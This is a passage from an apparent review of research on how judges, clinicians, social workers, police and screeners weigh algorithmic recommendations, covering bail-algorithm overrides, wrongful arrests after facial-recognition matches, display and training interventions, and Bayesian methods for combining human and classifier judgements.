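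Planted errors can still reveal harm that doesn't come from how readers weigh the evidence. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which readers' median hit rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. Eye tracking showed that the readers were less likely to look at the cancers and looked at them for less time. These readers seem to have gathered less evidence of their own, which would give them less reason to overrule the AI even if they weighed everything they saw correctly.

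## Evidence from deployed systems and reported cases

In most of the experiments with clinicians, no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The judges, social workers and police officers in field studies make decisions with real consequences, often in a few minutes, with a tool they may have used for years. They may also know things about a case that an experiment could not include. Field data are therefore closer to how operators behave in practice, but with such data it is much harder to tell whether an operator was right.

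### Outcomes that nobody observes

In many American courts, an algorithm predicts whether a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial, and a judge makes the decision. The court can observe how the defendant behaves only if the judge releases them. When a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody can check whether the override was right, which statisticians call the selective labels problem.

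Testing an algorithm only on released defendants can give misleading results. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes how the problem gets worse when the judge knows things that the records leave out. For example, a judge may detain one of two defendants with the same score because that defendant threatened a witness. The released defendants are then safer than their scores suggest, so the algorithm looks better than it is.

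In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city and found that the raw data alone could not establish how many judges did worse than the algorithm. The share could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether none, some or all of the detained defendants would have misbehaved if released.

### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

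Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by using the court's rota. About 60 judges take turns on shifts that run day and night, so chance largely decides which judge a defendant gets, and all the judges face a similar mix of people. In an invented example, some judges release 80% of the defendants whose risk score is below a cutoff, and 13% of those released misbehave. Other judges release 90% of such defendants, and 14% of those released misbehave. Extending a line through these two points to 100% suggests that 15% would misbehave if a judge released the whole group, as the algorithm would with that cutoff. The method works only if the line is roughly right, but several ways of drawing it gave similar results.

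The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 83% of defendants with an algorithm that released the 83% with the lowest scores. Matching the release rates removes differences in leniency, so the comparison measures how well each ranks defendants by risk, much as d′ measures discriminability separately from the cutoff.

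The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of those recommendations and 12% of the recommendations to release. The algorithm still affected their decisions, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where its recommendation switched from release to detention.

At the judges' existing release rates, their overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, so their overrides added information. Angelova and colleagues reported the same shares in their 2025 published version. The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to reliably place each judge in a group.

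The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants who looked alike in the data the algorithm used. An override rate is therefore a poor guide to whether overrides help. The two groups seem to have used the rest of the file differently. Angelova and colleagues found that the worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating factors that officials had noted. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race.

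These judges had usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted under five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything from the defendant in person. The study also did not measure beliefs, so it cannot distinguish judges who gave the score too little weight from judges who weighed it properly but misread everything else.

### A trial in which the judge did better than the recommendation

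A randomised trial can get round the selective labels problem in a different way. Suppose a judge handles two random groups of 1,000 defendants, one without a risk score and one with it. Without the score, the judge releases 750 people without bail, of whom 180 commit a new offence and 570 do not. With it, the judge releases 740, of whom 165 offend and 575 do not. Let N be the number in each group who would stay out of trouble if released. The judge's mistakes are the released people who offend plus the harmless people who had to post bail:

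without the score: 180 + (N − 570) = N − 390

with the score: 165 + (N − 575) = N − 410

Nobody knows N, but randomisation makes it about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when they are compared. In this invented example, the score prevented 20 mistakes, although the total number of mistakes is still unknown.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 1,891 first-arrest cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge received the Public Safety Assessment in a randomly chosen subset of cases. It consists of risk scores based on age and criminal history, with a recommendation for or against cash bail. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it from 70% to 75.5% but had no significant effect on mistakes. The judge's overrides did not become noticeably more accurate either.

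Following every recommendation would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have behaved well without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that the judge working alone was preferable if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested for a new crime. Below that ratio, the data do not show which is better. The researchers call their data interim and their results an illustration of the method.

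This result can be consistent with the finding that most judges do worse than an algorithm, because the two comparisons differ. Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm's release rate to match each judge's. The Dane County comparison used the algorithm's own cutoff, which was stricter than the judge's. According to counts in an earlier version by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the assessment recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%, with or without the assessment. A stricter cutoff produces more needless bail even if the score ranks defendants better than the judge does. The trial is therefore good evidence that the recommendations were harsh, but only weak evidence that the judge was better at predicting.

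### When decisions change for reasons other than belief

In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law allows judges at bail hearings to consider only the risk of misconduct. Judges at sentencing may have other aims, so they can deliberately override an algorithm even when they accept its prediction.

Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders on either side of the score at which the recommendation changed. Those who just qualified for an alternative to prison were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet judges diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion.

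Stevenson and Doleac compared changes among offenders who were eligible for scoring with changes among those who were not. This design accounts for trends that affect both groups, provided the groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. The tool did not change the incarceration rate for nonviolent offenders, and there was no robust evidence that it reduced reoffending. One reason was that judges tended to be lenient with young offenders, whom the tool rated as high risk. Use of the scores raised young defendants' probability of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, while full compliance would have raised it by 15. In the 2024 version, Stevenson and Doleac again conclude that the judges' systematic deviations suggest that they had other objectives. A judge can accept the tool's risk rating of a 19-year-old and still be lenient because they think the offender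 deserves a second chance.

Operators can also follow a recommendation for reasons that have little to do with belief. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright argues that the recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice may face less blame if it goes wrong. In terms of the theory, this shifts the cutoff by changing how heavily each kind of error weighs against the other, without changing the probability.

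Elections seem to have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendant misconduct hardly changed. The judges are unlikely to have thought that the algorithm was temporarily more accurate.

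### Child-protection workers

When someone reports suspected abuse, social workers decide whether to investigate the family. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial involving 4,681 children in a Colorado county. Teams of about six workers discussed each report. For roughly half of the families, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. The researchers measured harm from hospital records, which were available whether or not workers investigated the family.

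Injury-related hospital visits were 6 percentage points (29%) lower among children whose scores workers could see. The main hospital analysis covers only the 3,431 children reported in the first year. Grimon and Mills did not preregister this restriction, but they report similar results for the full sample.

The workers investigated about as many families as before, and no more of the children with high scores, so they did not achieve this by deferring to the score. The score summarised the family's history, most of which workers could already look up, but it did not use the new allegation. Notes from the meetings suggest that workers who had the score spent more of the discussion on the allegation and on who had custody of the children. If so, the tool helped by letting workers give more attention to evidence it lacked, an effect that the weighted form of Bayes' theorem does not describe.

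Workers also picked out children with high scores who later came to little harm, so their departures from the score were informative. The comparison with the score alone favours the teams, but this result is less certain, because the comparison is imprecise and no family in the trial had its case decided by the score alone. About 170 workers took part, whereas the bail data from Dane County, as Grimon and Mills point out, concern a single judge.

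Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report a second randomised evaluation, of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors in this trial did act on high scores. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Both trials found that the score helped, but apparently for different reasons. The Northampton outcome is also less independent of the decision, because moving a child out of the home may change who can report maltreatment as well as how much occurs.

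Grimon and Mills cite a 2020 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues as evidence that experts partly correct algorithmic glitches. A technical fault had caused a child-protection tool to display some wrong scores, and call workers were less likely to follow the tool in those cases. The workers must have relied on something other than the displayed score, so their overrides added information. These errors occurred during ordinary work, unlike the planted errors in the mammography experiment.

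Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range. This could be neglect, but it could also be sensible, because the likelihood ratio of a middling score is often near 1, and an ideal operator would then barely change their belief.

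### Drug alerts in hospitals

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription might be dangerous, for instance because two drugs interact. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a systematic review in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. People often take such figures as proof of alert fatigue, which is plausible because people in laboratory studies respond less to alarms that are often false.

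The rate at which doctors override alerts does not measure how well they tell valid alerts from false ones. If one alert in ten concerns a prescription that needs changing, a doctor who recognised every such case would override 90% of alerts and make no mistakes, while a doctor who overrode 90% at random would let through about nine in ten of the prescriptions that needed changing.

The selective labels problem also appears here, but in reverse. When a doctor overrides an alert, the patient takes the drug and the hospital can see whether harm follows, but when the doctor accepts the alert and changes the prescription, nobody learns whether the original would have caused harm. A hospital that counted only injuries after overrides would therefore detect harm from ignoring alerts but miss the harm from following false ones.

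*Learning from Disagreement* proposes using overrides to train clinical software, on the grounds that each one records an expert's preference for a different action. That would work well if most overrides came from knowledge of the patient. But most overrides by the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study made decisions worse, and software trained to imitate them would have learned the judges' mistakes.

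### Arrests after a wrong face match

Police use face-recognition software to search a database for people who resemble someone in an image. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* reports that police in the United States have wrongfully arrested at least 15 people after incorrect results. Such cases can show how a failure happens, but not how often. Calculating a rate would require the number of searches, and a match that an officer checks and discards leads to no arrest or lawsuit. Much of what is known also comes from plaintiffs' complaints, which courts have not yet tested.

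Robert Dillon's case is the most detailed. In November 2023 a man tried to lure a girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. According to the lawsuit, as described in Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026), an officer used his phone to photograph security footage on a screen, and the face in the pictures was blurred and partly in shadow. A facial recognition search returned Dillon, who lived 300 miles away, as a 93% match. The restaurant's manager had called the suspect a regular customer, and a check of number-plate readers did not find Dillon's cars in the area. Police arrested him in August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after his lawyer showed that he had been at work. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, one of the agencies involved, declined to comment because of the lawsuit.

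Other complaints describe a similar failure to look for further evidence. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent six months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. The police deny wrongdoing, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026). In Kentucky, police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit go ahead, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge did not decide whether the detective did what Osorio alleges.

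A match needs corroboration because most of the candidates a search returns can be wrong. Suppose the software compares an image with one million faces and wrongly matches one face in 100,000. Each search then returns about ten wrong candidates. If the right person is in the database half the time, and the software finds them 95% of the time when they are, a search also returns an average of 0.475 right candidates. Only about 4.5% of the candidates (0.475/10.475) are then right.

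The odds form of Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. Before the search, each face has about a one in two million chance of being the right one. A match has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.00001, or 95,000, which is over 5,000 times that of the alarm in the baggage example. The odds that a matched face is the right one are still only about 1 to 21, because the search included so many innocent people. The next table varies the database size and error rate and keeps the other assumptions the same.

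| Faces searched | Wrong matches | Wrong candidates per search | Candidates who are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 4.5% |
| 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 0.5% |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 | 32% |

The top candidate is more likely to be right than the tenth. But even if the software always ranked the right person first when it found them, the top candidate would be right in only 47.5% of searches, because half the time the right person is not in the database. Dillon's complaint, quoted in WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026), says that every candidate is wrong if the suspect is not in the database, and calls this a false positive rate of 100%. In the terms used here, the predictive value has fallen to zero, while the false-alarm rate may still be one in 100,000. The 93% in the police report should not be read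 as the predictive value either, because such scores usually measure how similar two images are.

A restaurant employee also picked Dillon's photograph out of a line-up, and the arrest warrant relied on both this and the match. But the software had selected Dillon because he looked like the man in the footage, so even if he was innocent, a witness was more likely to pick him than an innocent suspect found some other way. Suppose a witness picks the culprit 70% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time. The identification then has a likelihood ratio of 7 and would raise the probability from 4.5% to 25%. If the witness would pick an innocent lookalike 40% of the time, the ratio is only 1.75 and the probability rises to 7.7%. An officer who treats the match and the line-up as independent counts the resemblance twice, which is signal dependence neglect.

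The evidence in Dillon's favour did not depend on his face. If one regular customer in 100 lives 300 miles from the restaurant, and 80% of the wrong candidates in a statewide database live that far away, his address has a likelihood ratio of 0.0125. That would lower the probability that he was the right match from 7.7% to about 0.1%.

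## What displays, order of work and training change

An airport can try to improve screening by changing how its screeners use their classifier, as well as by buying a better one. Researchers have tried changing what appears on the screen, when it appears and what operators learn beforehand. A fair test has to measure how operators respond to the classifier's correct outputs as well as its errors, because operators who simply follow it less will avoid some of its mistakes but also reject some of its correct outputs.

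### Which figure to show

*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) compared three ways of describing the same automated threat detector. Sixty participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while watching for a person in photographs from simulated drones. They could see only one of the two displays at a time, so they lost points on the joystick task when they checked the photographs. The detector gave an alarm when it found a threat and otherwise stayed silent.

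Every participant worked with a weaker detector (d′ of 1.5) and a stronger one (d′ of 3). One group learned the detector's predictive values, another learned the share of all its outputs that were correct, and a third learned its hit rate and correct-rejection rate (one minus the false-alarm rate). Nobody learned the base rate, which was 30%. Each cell of the table lists the weaker detector first.

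| What participants learned | Figure most relevant to silence | Silent trials they left unchecked | Average score out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 92% / 97% | 84% / 91% | 10.97 / 12.22 |
| Overall accuracy | 74% / 90% | 47% / 80% | 10.58 / 12.15 |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 69% / 89% | 38% / 60% | 9.93 / 11.38 |

The group shown hit and correct-rejection rates scored significantly lower than the other two. All three groups detected threats about equally well, but this group checked the photographs so often that its joystick scores suffered.

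Participants may have taken whichever figure they had as the probability that the detector's silence was right. The weaker detector stayed silent on 69% of the trials without a threat, but its silence was right 92% of the time. Someone who mistook the first figure for the second would check far too often. This explanation fits the stronger detector less well, because participants behaved quite differently with its figures of 90% and 89%.

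Du and colleagues treat 92% and 97% as the ideal rates of relying on a detector's silence, but this is probability matching, and the same choice is best on every silent trial. An operator who never checked the photographs would lose at most 0.38 points per silent trial with the weaker detector and 0.16 with the stronger one. If checking them loses the operator more points than that on the joystick task, the best rate of relying on silence is 100%.

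They also suggest testing natural frequencies, which are counts of cases instead of percentages, such as the 180 true alarms out of 670 in the baggage example. They cite several studies, the earliest by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage in 1995, in which people reasoned more accurately with natural frequencies.

Counts already include the base rate, which makes it harder to neglect but also means that counts go out of date when the base rate changes, as predictive values do. People who reason better about a written problem also may not use a live alarm better, and Du and colleagues' participants never saw counts.

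### How to show confidence

Bartlett and McCarley (2019) reused their mineral-sorting task and its 93% accurate classifier in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*. In two experiments, the classifier's label came with a raw number, a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating. In a third, it came with a verbal expression of confidence, either alone or with a spatial display. Participants performed about equally well with every format, and no better than some of the least efficient strategies would produce.

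This is compatible with Du and colleagues' result. In the mineral task, the classifier was equally accurate for both colours. If the colours are also equally common, its hit rate, correct-rejection rate and predictive value are all 93%, so participants could not confuse them. They had trouble weighing the label against what they saw in the sample, and no format combined the two for them. Du and colleagues' participants mainly had to decide when to look at the photographs, and a predictive value is directly relevant to that decision.

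Display format may still matter in some tasks. Du and colleagues describe a combat-identification experiment from 2011 in which people relied on the device more appropriately when the display integrated the device's reliability with its output. But they cite a sonar experiment in which rings showing the likelihood of a target did not help people tell targets from noise.

People can perform worse with a more detailed alarm. Zhou gave 18 graduate students simulated subway X-rays and compared a binary alarm with a likelihood alarm, which had four messages from "Danger" to "Safe". When the classifier was right 90% of the time, students did better with the binary alarm. With the likelihood alarm, their sensitivity (d′) averaged 1.87, lower than the classifier's own 2.56. At 70% and 80% accuracy, the difference between the alarms could have been due to chance.

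An ideal operator would do at least as well with the likelihood alarm as with the binary one, because they could treat its two upper messages as "Danger" and its two lower ones as "Safe". The extra messages may have led students to second-guess the alarm. At 90% accuracy, only 43% of images marked "Warning" held a forbidden item, and students had nine seconds to judge each image. However, each accuracy level had only six students. Zhou also excluded one participant for being less accurate than the classifier, although underusing a good classifier can produce that result.

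The students' preferences also seemed to depend on accuracy. They tended to favour the likelihood alarm at 70%, the binary alarm at 80%, and at 90% an automated mode that hid the images the classifier labelled safe. Of these comparisons, only the ratings of perceived reliability at 90% differed significantly.

### Judging first or seeing the output first

An ideal operator would reach the same belief whether they saw the classifier's output before or after examining the case themselves, because log-odds add up to the same total in any order. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this holds for 19 veterinary radiologists. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw an AI's confidence in every finding from the start, with a red triangle wherever it reached 60%. The other eight saw this only after recording their own answers,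 which they could then change.

The eight radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, and revised only about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. The endoscopists in Reverberi and colleagues' experiment gave up their first answers far more readily, but they had given those answers at least two weeks earlier. People may find it harder to abandon an answer they have just recorded, or may think reopening the case isn't worth the effort.

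The red triangle had more influence on radiologists who saw the AI from the start. They marked 20% of findings as present when the AI's confidence was 55–59%, and 48% when it was 60–65%. A few points of confidence cannot justify a 28-point jump. Some of the jump comes from the X-rays themselves, since radiologists who judged first, and had mostly decided before seeing any triangle, marked 25% and 40%. The triangle probably accounts for the remaining 13 points.

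Neither order clearly led to better diagnoses. Radiologists who saw the AI first were right on 91% of findings, those who judged first on 90%, and the AI alone on 94%. Only 7% of the findings were present, so marking them all absent would have been right 93% of the time. Discriminability (d′) is therefore more informative than accuracy here, and the group averages give about 2.4 for seeing the AI first, 2.3 for judging first and 2.5 for the AI alone. On the findings with the most reliable correct answers, radiologists who saw the AI first did better than those who judged first when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and worse when the AI was wrong (62% against 66%).

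A larger trial also found little overall difference. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with theirs. Physicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it went second. The 3-point difference has a 95% interval from −1.7 to 7.6, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a 10-point difference. But physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts most relevant to treatment.

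Those who consulted the AI second had first scored 75% on the same cases using conventional resources. Their gain of about 7 points therefore includes any benefit from looking at the cases again. Their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The AI's answers also changed when it went second. Everett and colleagues checked a sample of 58 cases for whether the AI's analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses. It included all three in 48% of cases when the physician answered first and in 3% when the AI answered first. A language model that has read the physician's answer may repeat it, and a physician who takes this as independent confirmation counts their own opinion twice.

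Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own judgement. Asking operators for their own answer first is therefore a plausible safeguard when the classifier is weak or its errors are easy for them to spot, but it may worsen automation neglect if the classifier is better than the operator.

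### Prompts that force a pause

Asking for a first answer is one of several "cognitive forcing" methods, which are meant to make people think before they accept an output. Others provide the AI's advice only on request, or make the user wait while it loads. Fogliato and colleagues report that in earlier experiments such methods improved performance and reduced reliance on the AI, but took more time.

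Not everyone benefits. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that participants in a Harvard experiment disliked the prompts, and that those already inclined to reason things through benefited most. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. They failed particularly among people less inclined to think hard, who presumably needed them most.

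### Warnings and training

Operators may also use a classifier better if they know more about its errors. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked participants to diagnose a fictitious disease from pictures of tissue, first in 60 samples with an AI that made systematic errors and then in 25 without it. Some had read that the AI was right 80% of the time, others that it was wrong 20% of the time.

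Participants who read about the errors were less likely to follow wrong suggestions, and less likely to repeat the AI's bias when they later worked alone. The two descriptions contain the same information, so an ideal operator would have responded to both in the same way. In a second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and biases also helped. But in a third, participants who had the AI and the warning still made more errors than participants who had no AI.

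Longer training does not fully prevent automation bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

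Physicians with the original recommendations scored 84.9%, and those with the altered ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. This is an average over all six cases, three of which contained errors. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, the loss there was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, which they were free to ignore.

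The trial shows that wrong advice can mislead trained physicians. It does not show that the training failed, because every participant had received it. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so the physicians who received the altered recommendations may have done better or worse than they would have alone.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial of similar design that tested a remedy. In it, 72 trained physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained errors. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

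The researchers call this a behavioural nudge, but the traffic light also gave physicians new evidence, the average rating from three other language models. It therefore worked like the second machine in Cazares's cargo example, and even an ideal physician would have scored higher with it. The trial is good evidence for adding an independent check, but it cannot show whether physicians became better at judging ChatGPT's advice themselves.

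Training can also improve people's queries. In *Boosting LLM-assisted diagnosis*, radiology residents used a language model to help interpret brain scans, before and after a ten-minute tutorial. With the model, they did significantly better than with an ordinary internet search, but only after the tutorial. By then, almost all their queries were specific instructions, so the gain may have come from getting better answers rather than from using the same answers better.

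### Showing the output only in some cases

Some researchers have tried to work around people's errors in weighing advice by choosing when to give it. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), people made a prediction, and a program then either showed them an algorithm's assessment or withheld it. These people predicted more accurately than those who received the assessment every time. The program tended to give advice when the algorithm was more accurate than the person's first prediction, and people responded more strongly to this occasional advice than to constant advice.

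Selective advice helps people who can't tell when advice is useful, because the program already withholds some advice that wouldn't help. People who receive no advice can also infer that their first answer is probably good enough.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) suggests that people are most likely to reject an AI's advice when they are confident in their own answer, even if that answer is wrong and they most need the advice. In 206 cases where a participant's first answer differed from the AI's, participants adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own and 36% of the time when they were most confident. The analysis is exploratory and covers only 27 participants.

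*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) models a coarser output, which recommends one of two actions or makes no recommendation. For example, a hiring program might recommend some applicants, advise against others and leave the rest to the manager. Withholding a recommendation forces the manager to make an active decision, which may help when the manager knows better. The radiologists who did best without the AI's uncertain predictions might also benefit, but the program's designer has to know in advance when the human knows better.

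Another option is to show a shortlist. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) models a program that picks a few items from a larger set and a person who chooses one of them. Suppose a program ranks the right item first 70% of the time and includes it in the top two 90% of the time. A person who can then pick it out of the two 85% of the time will be right in 76.5% of cases, more often than the program alone. This depends on the person judging the items independently of the program's order. Donahue and colleagues prove that if the person is anchored on that order, the combination always does strictly worse. Police officers who receive a ranked list of faces could easily be anchored on its order.

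### Letting a program combine the judgements

If people weigh a classifier's output badly, a program could do the weighing for them. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, developed a method for doing this when a person gives a label and a classifier gives probabilities. It uses Bayes' theorem:

probability of category j ∝ probability that the person gives this label when the truth is j × classifier's probability for j

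The program estimates the person's error rates from examples with known answers. It also corrects the classifier's probabilities if they tend to be too extreme or too cautious. In one example, a person mistook a picture of a bear for a dog. The classifier gave "bear" a probability of 86%, which the correction lowered to 78%. Taking the person's answer into account lowered it to 74%, so the combined answer was still correct.

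Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on two sets of images that online workers had already labelled. For each set, the table shows error rates with one of the classifiers they tried.

| | Person | Classifier | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 4.62% | 6.10% | 2.85% |
| ImageNet-16H | 9.99% | 11.1% | 6.62% |

The person and the classifier combined made fewer errors than the person alone, even though the classifier was the weaker of the two. Kerrigan and colleagues found that as few as ten examples with known answers were enough to set up the combination.

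The correction for extreme probabilities serves the same purpose as the weight b in the equation for operators' beliefs. Kerrigan and colleagues found that the combination's error rate moved towards the classifier's when they made the classifier overconfident without changing its labels, and towards the person's when they made it underconfident. Both combinations were less accurate than one with a well-calibrated classifier.

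The method worked much less well when it used only the classifier's labels. The baggage example shows why. Suppose the screener with a d′ of 1.5 also reports only a label, calling 77% of bags with a banned item suspicious and 23% of the others. After an alarm, the probability of a banned item is 56% if the screener finds the bag suspicious and 10% if not. Without an alarm, it is 0.7% or 0.06%. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless search, the screener should search whenever the probability exceeds 2%. That means searching after every alarm and never without one, so the screener's own label makes no difference to the decision.

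The main weakness is the assumption that, for a given true category, the person's errors and the classifier's are independent. Kerrigan and colleagues found only weak dependence in their two datasets, but a radiologist and a program reading the same X-ray may rely on more of the same evidence, which the formula would then count twice. When Kerrigan and colleagues combined two machine classifiers, the result was often no better than the better classifier alone, probably because the two made similar mistakes. The workers who labelled the images were also not working with the program, and a screener who knew a program would adjust their answer might look less carefully.

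### Explaining the output

Letting a program make the final decision may not be acceptable where a person must remain in charge. Vicente and Matute note that the European Union's AI Act requires human supervision of AI in high-impact areas such as health. Designers often explain each output in the hope that the people supervising the AI will recognise the wrong ones.

Explanations seem to help when they make an output easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than working it out. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations, meant to make people think for themselves, reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared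 with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. A proposed path is easy to check when all its steps are visible, and hiding some leaves more for the user to work out.

Many classifier outputs offer no such shortcut. An explanation that highlights part of an X-ray shows a radiologist where to look, but the radiologist must still decide whether the shadow there is disease. This may be why the benefits do not show up on average. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

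## Whether departures from the Bayesian benchmark are mistakes

An operator who departs from the Bayesian benchmark may be reasoning correctly from wrong information about the classifier, saving effort, or weighing misses against false alarms differently from the designer. Designers who change displays, training or the order of work usually assume that such departures are mistakes, but these other explanations leave that assumption open to dispute.

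### The accuracy that operators lose

The main reason to call departures from the Bayesian benchmark mistakes is that they make operators less accurate than they could have been with the evidence they had. On average, the people who guessed ages and those who sorted minerals would have been more accurate if they had copied the classifier's labels, which would have taken no arithmetic.

Many researchers call reliance appropriate when people accept a classifier's correct outputs and reject its wrong ones. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that this definition leads to contradictions. When people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little, yet most of their errors may come from accepting its wrong outputs, which counts as relying on it too much.

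Guo and colleagues consider only cases where the operator's own answer differs from the classifier's. They define reliance as the share of those cases where the operator adopts the classifier's answer. Operators can lose accuracy by following the classifier too often or too rarely overall, or by following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose an operator and a classifier disagree on 200 yes-or-no cases, so one of them is right each time. The image is clear in 100 cases, where the classifier is right 90% of the time, and blurred in the other 100, where the classifier is right 30% of the time. The operator follows the classifier in 80 of the clear cases and 40 of the blurred ones.

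| Strategy | Expected correct answers out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Always follow the classifier | 120 |
| Follow it in all clear cases and no blurred ones | 160 |
| Follow it 120 times, in the best possible cases | 152 |
| What the operator does | 128 |

An ideal operator would get 40 more answers right than one who always followed the classifier, and Guo and colleagues express the operator's two losses as shares of this gain. The operator loses 8 correct answers by following the classifier 120 times instead of 100, which is a reliance loss of 20%. The operator loses another 24 by failing to tell the classifier's good outputs from its bad ones, which is a discrimination loss of 60%.

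Guo and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as themselves. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow the AI somewhat too often, but this accounted for very little of their loss, nearly all of which was discrimination loss. In another experiment, on predicting re-arrest, people who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss than people who saw the AI's prediction from the start.

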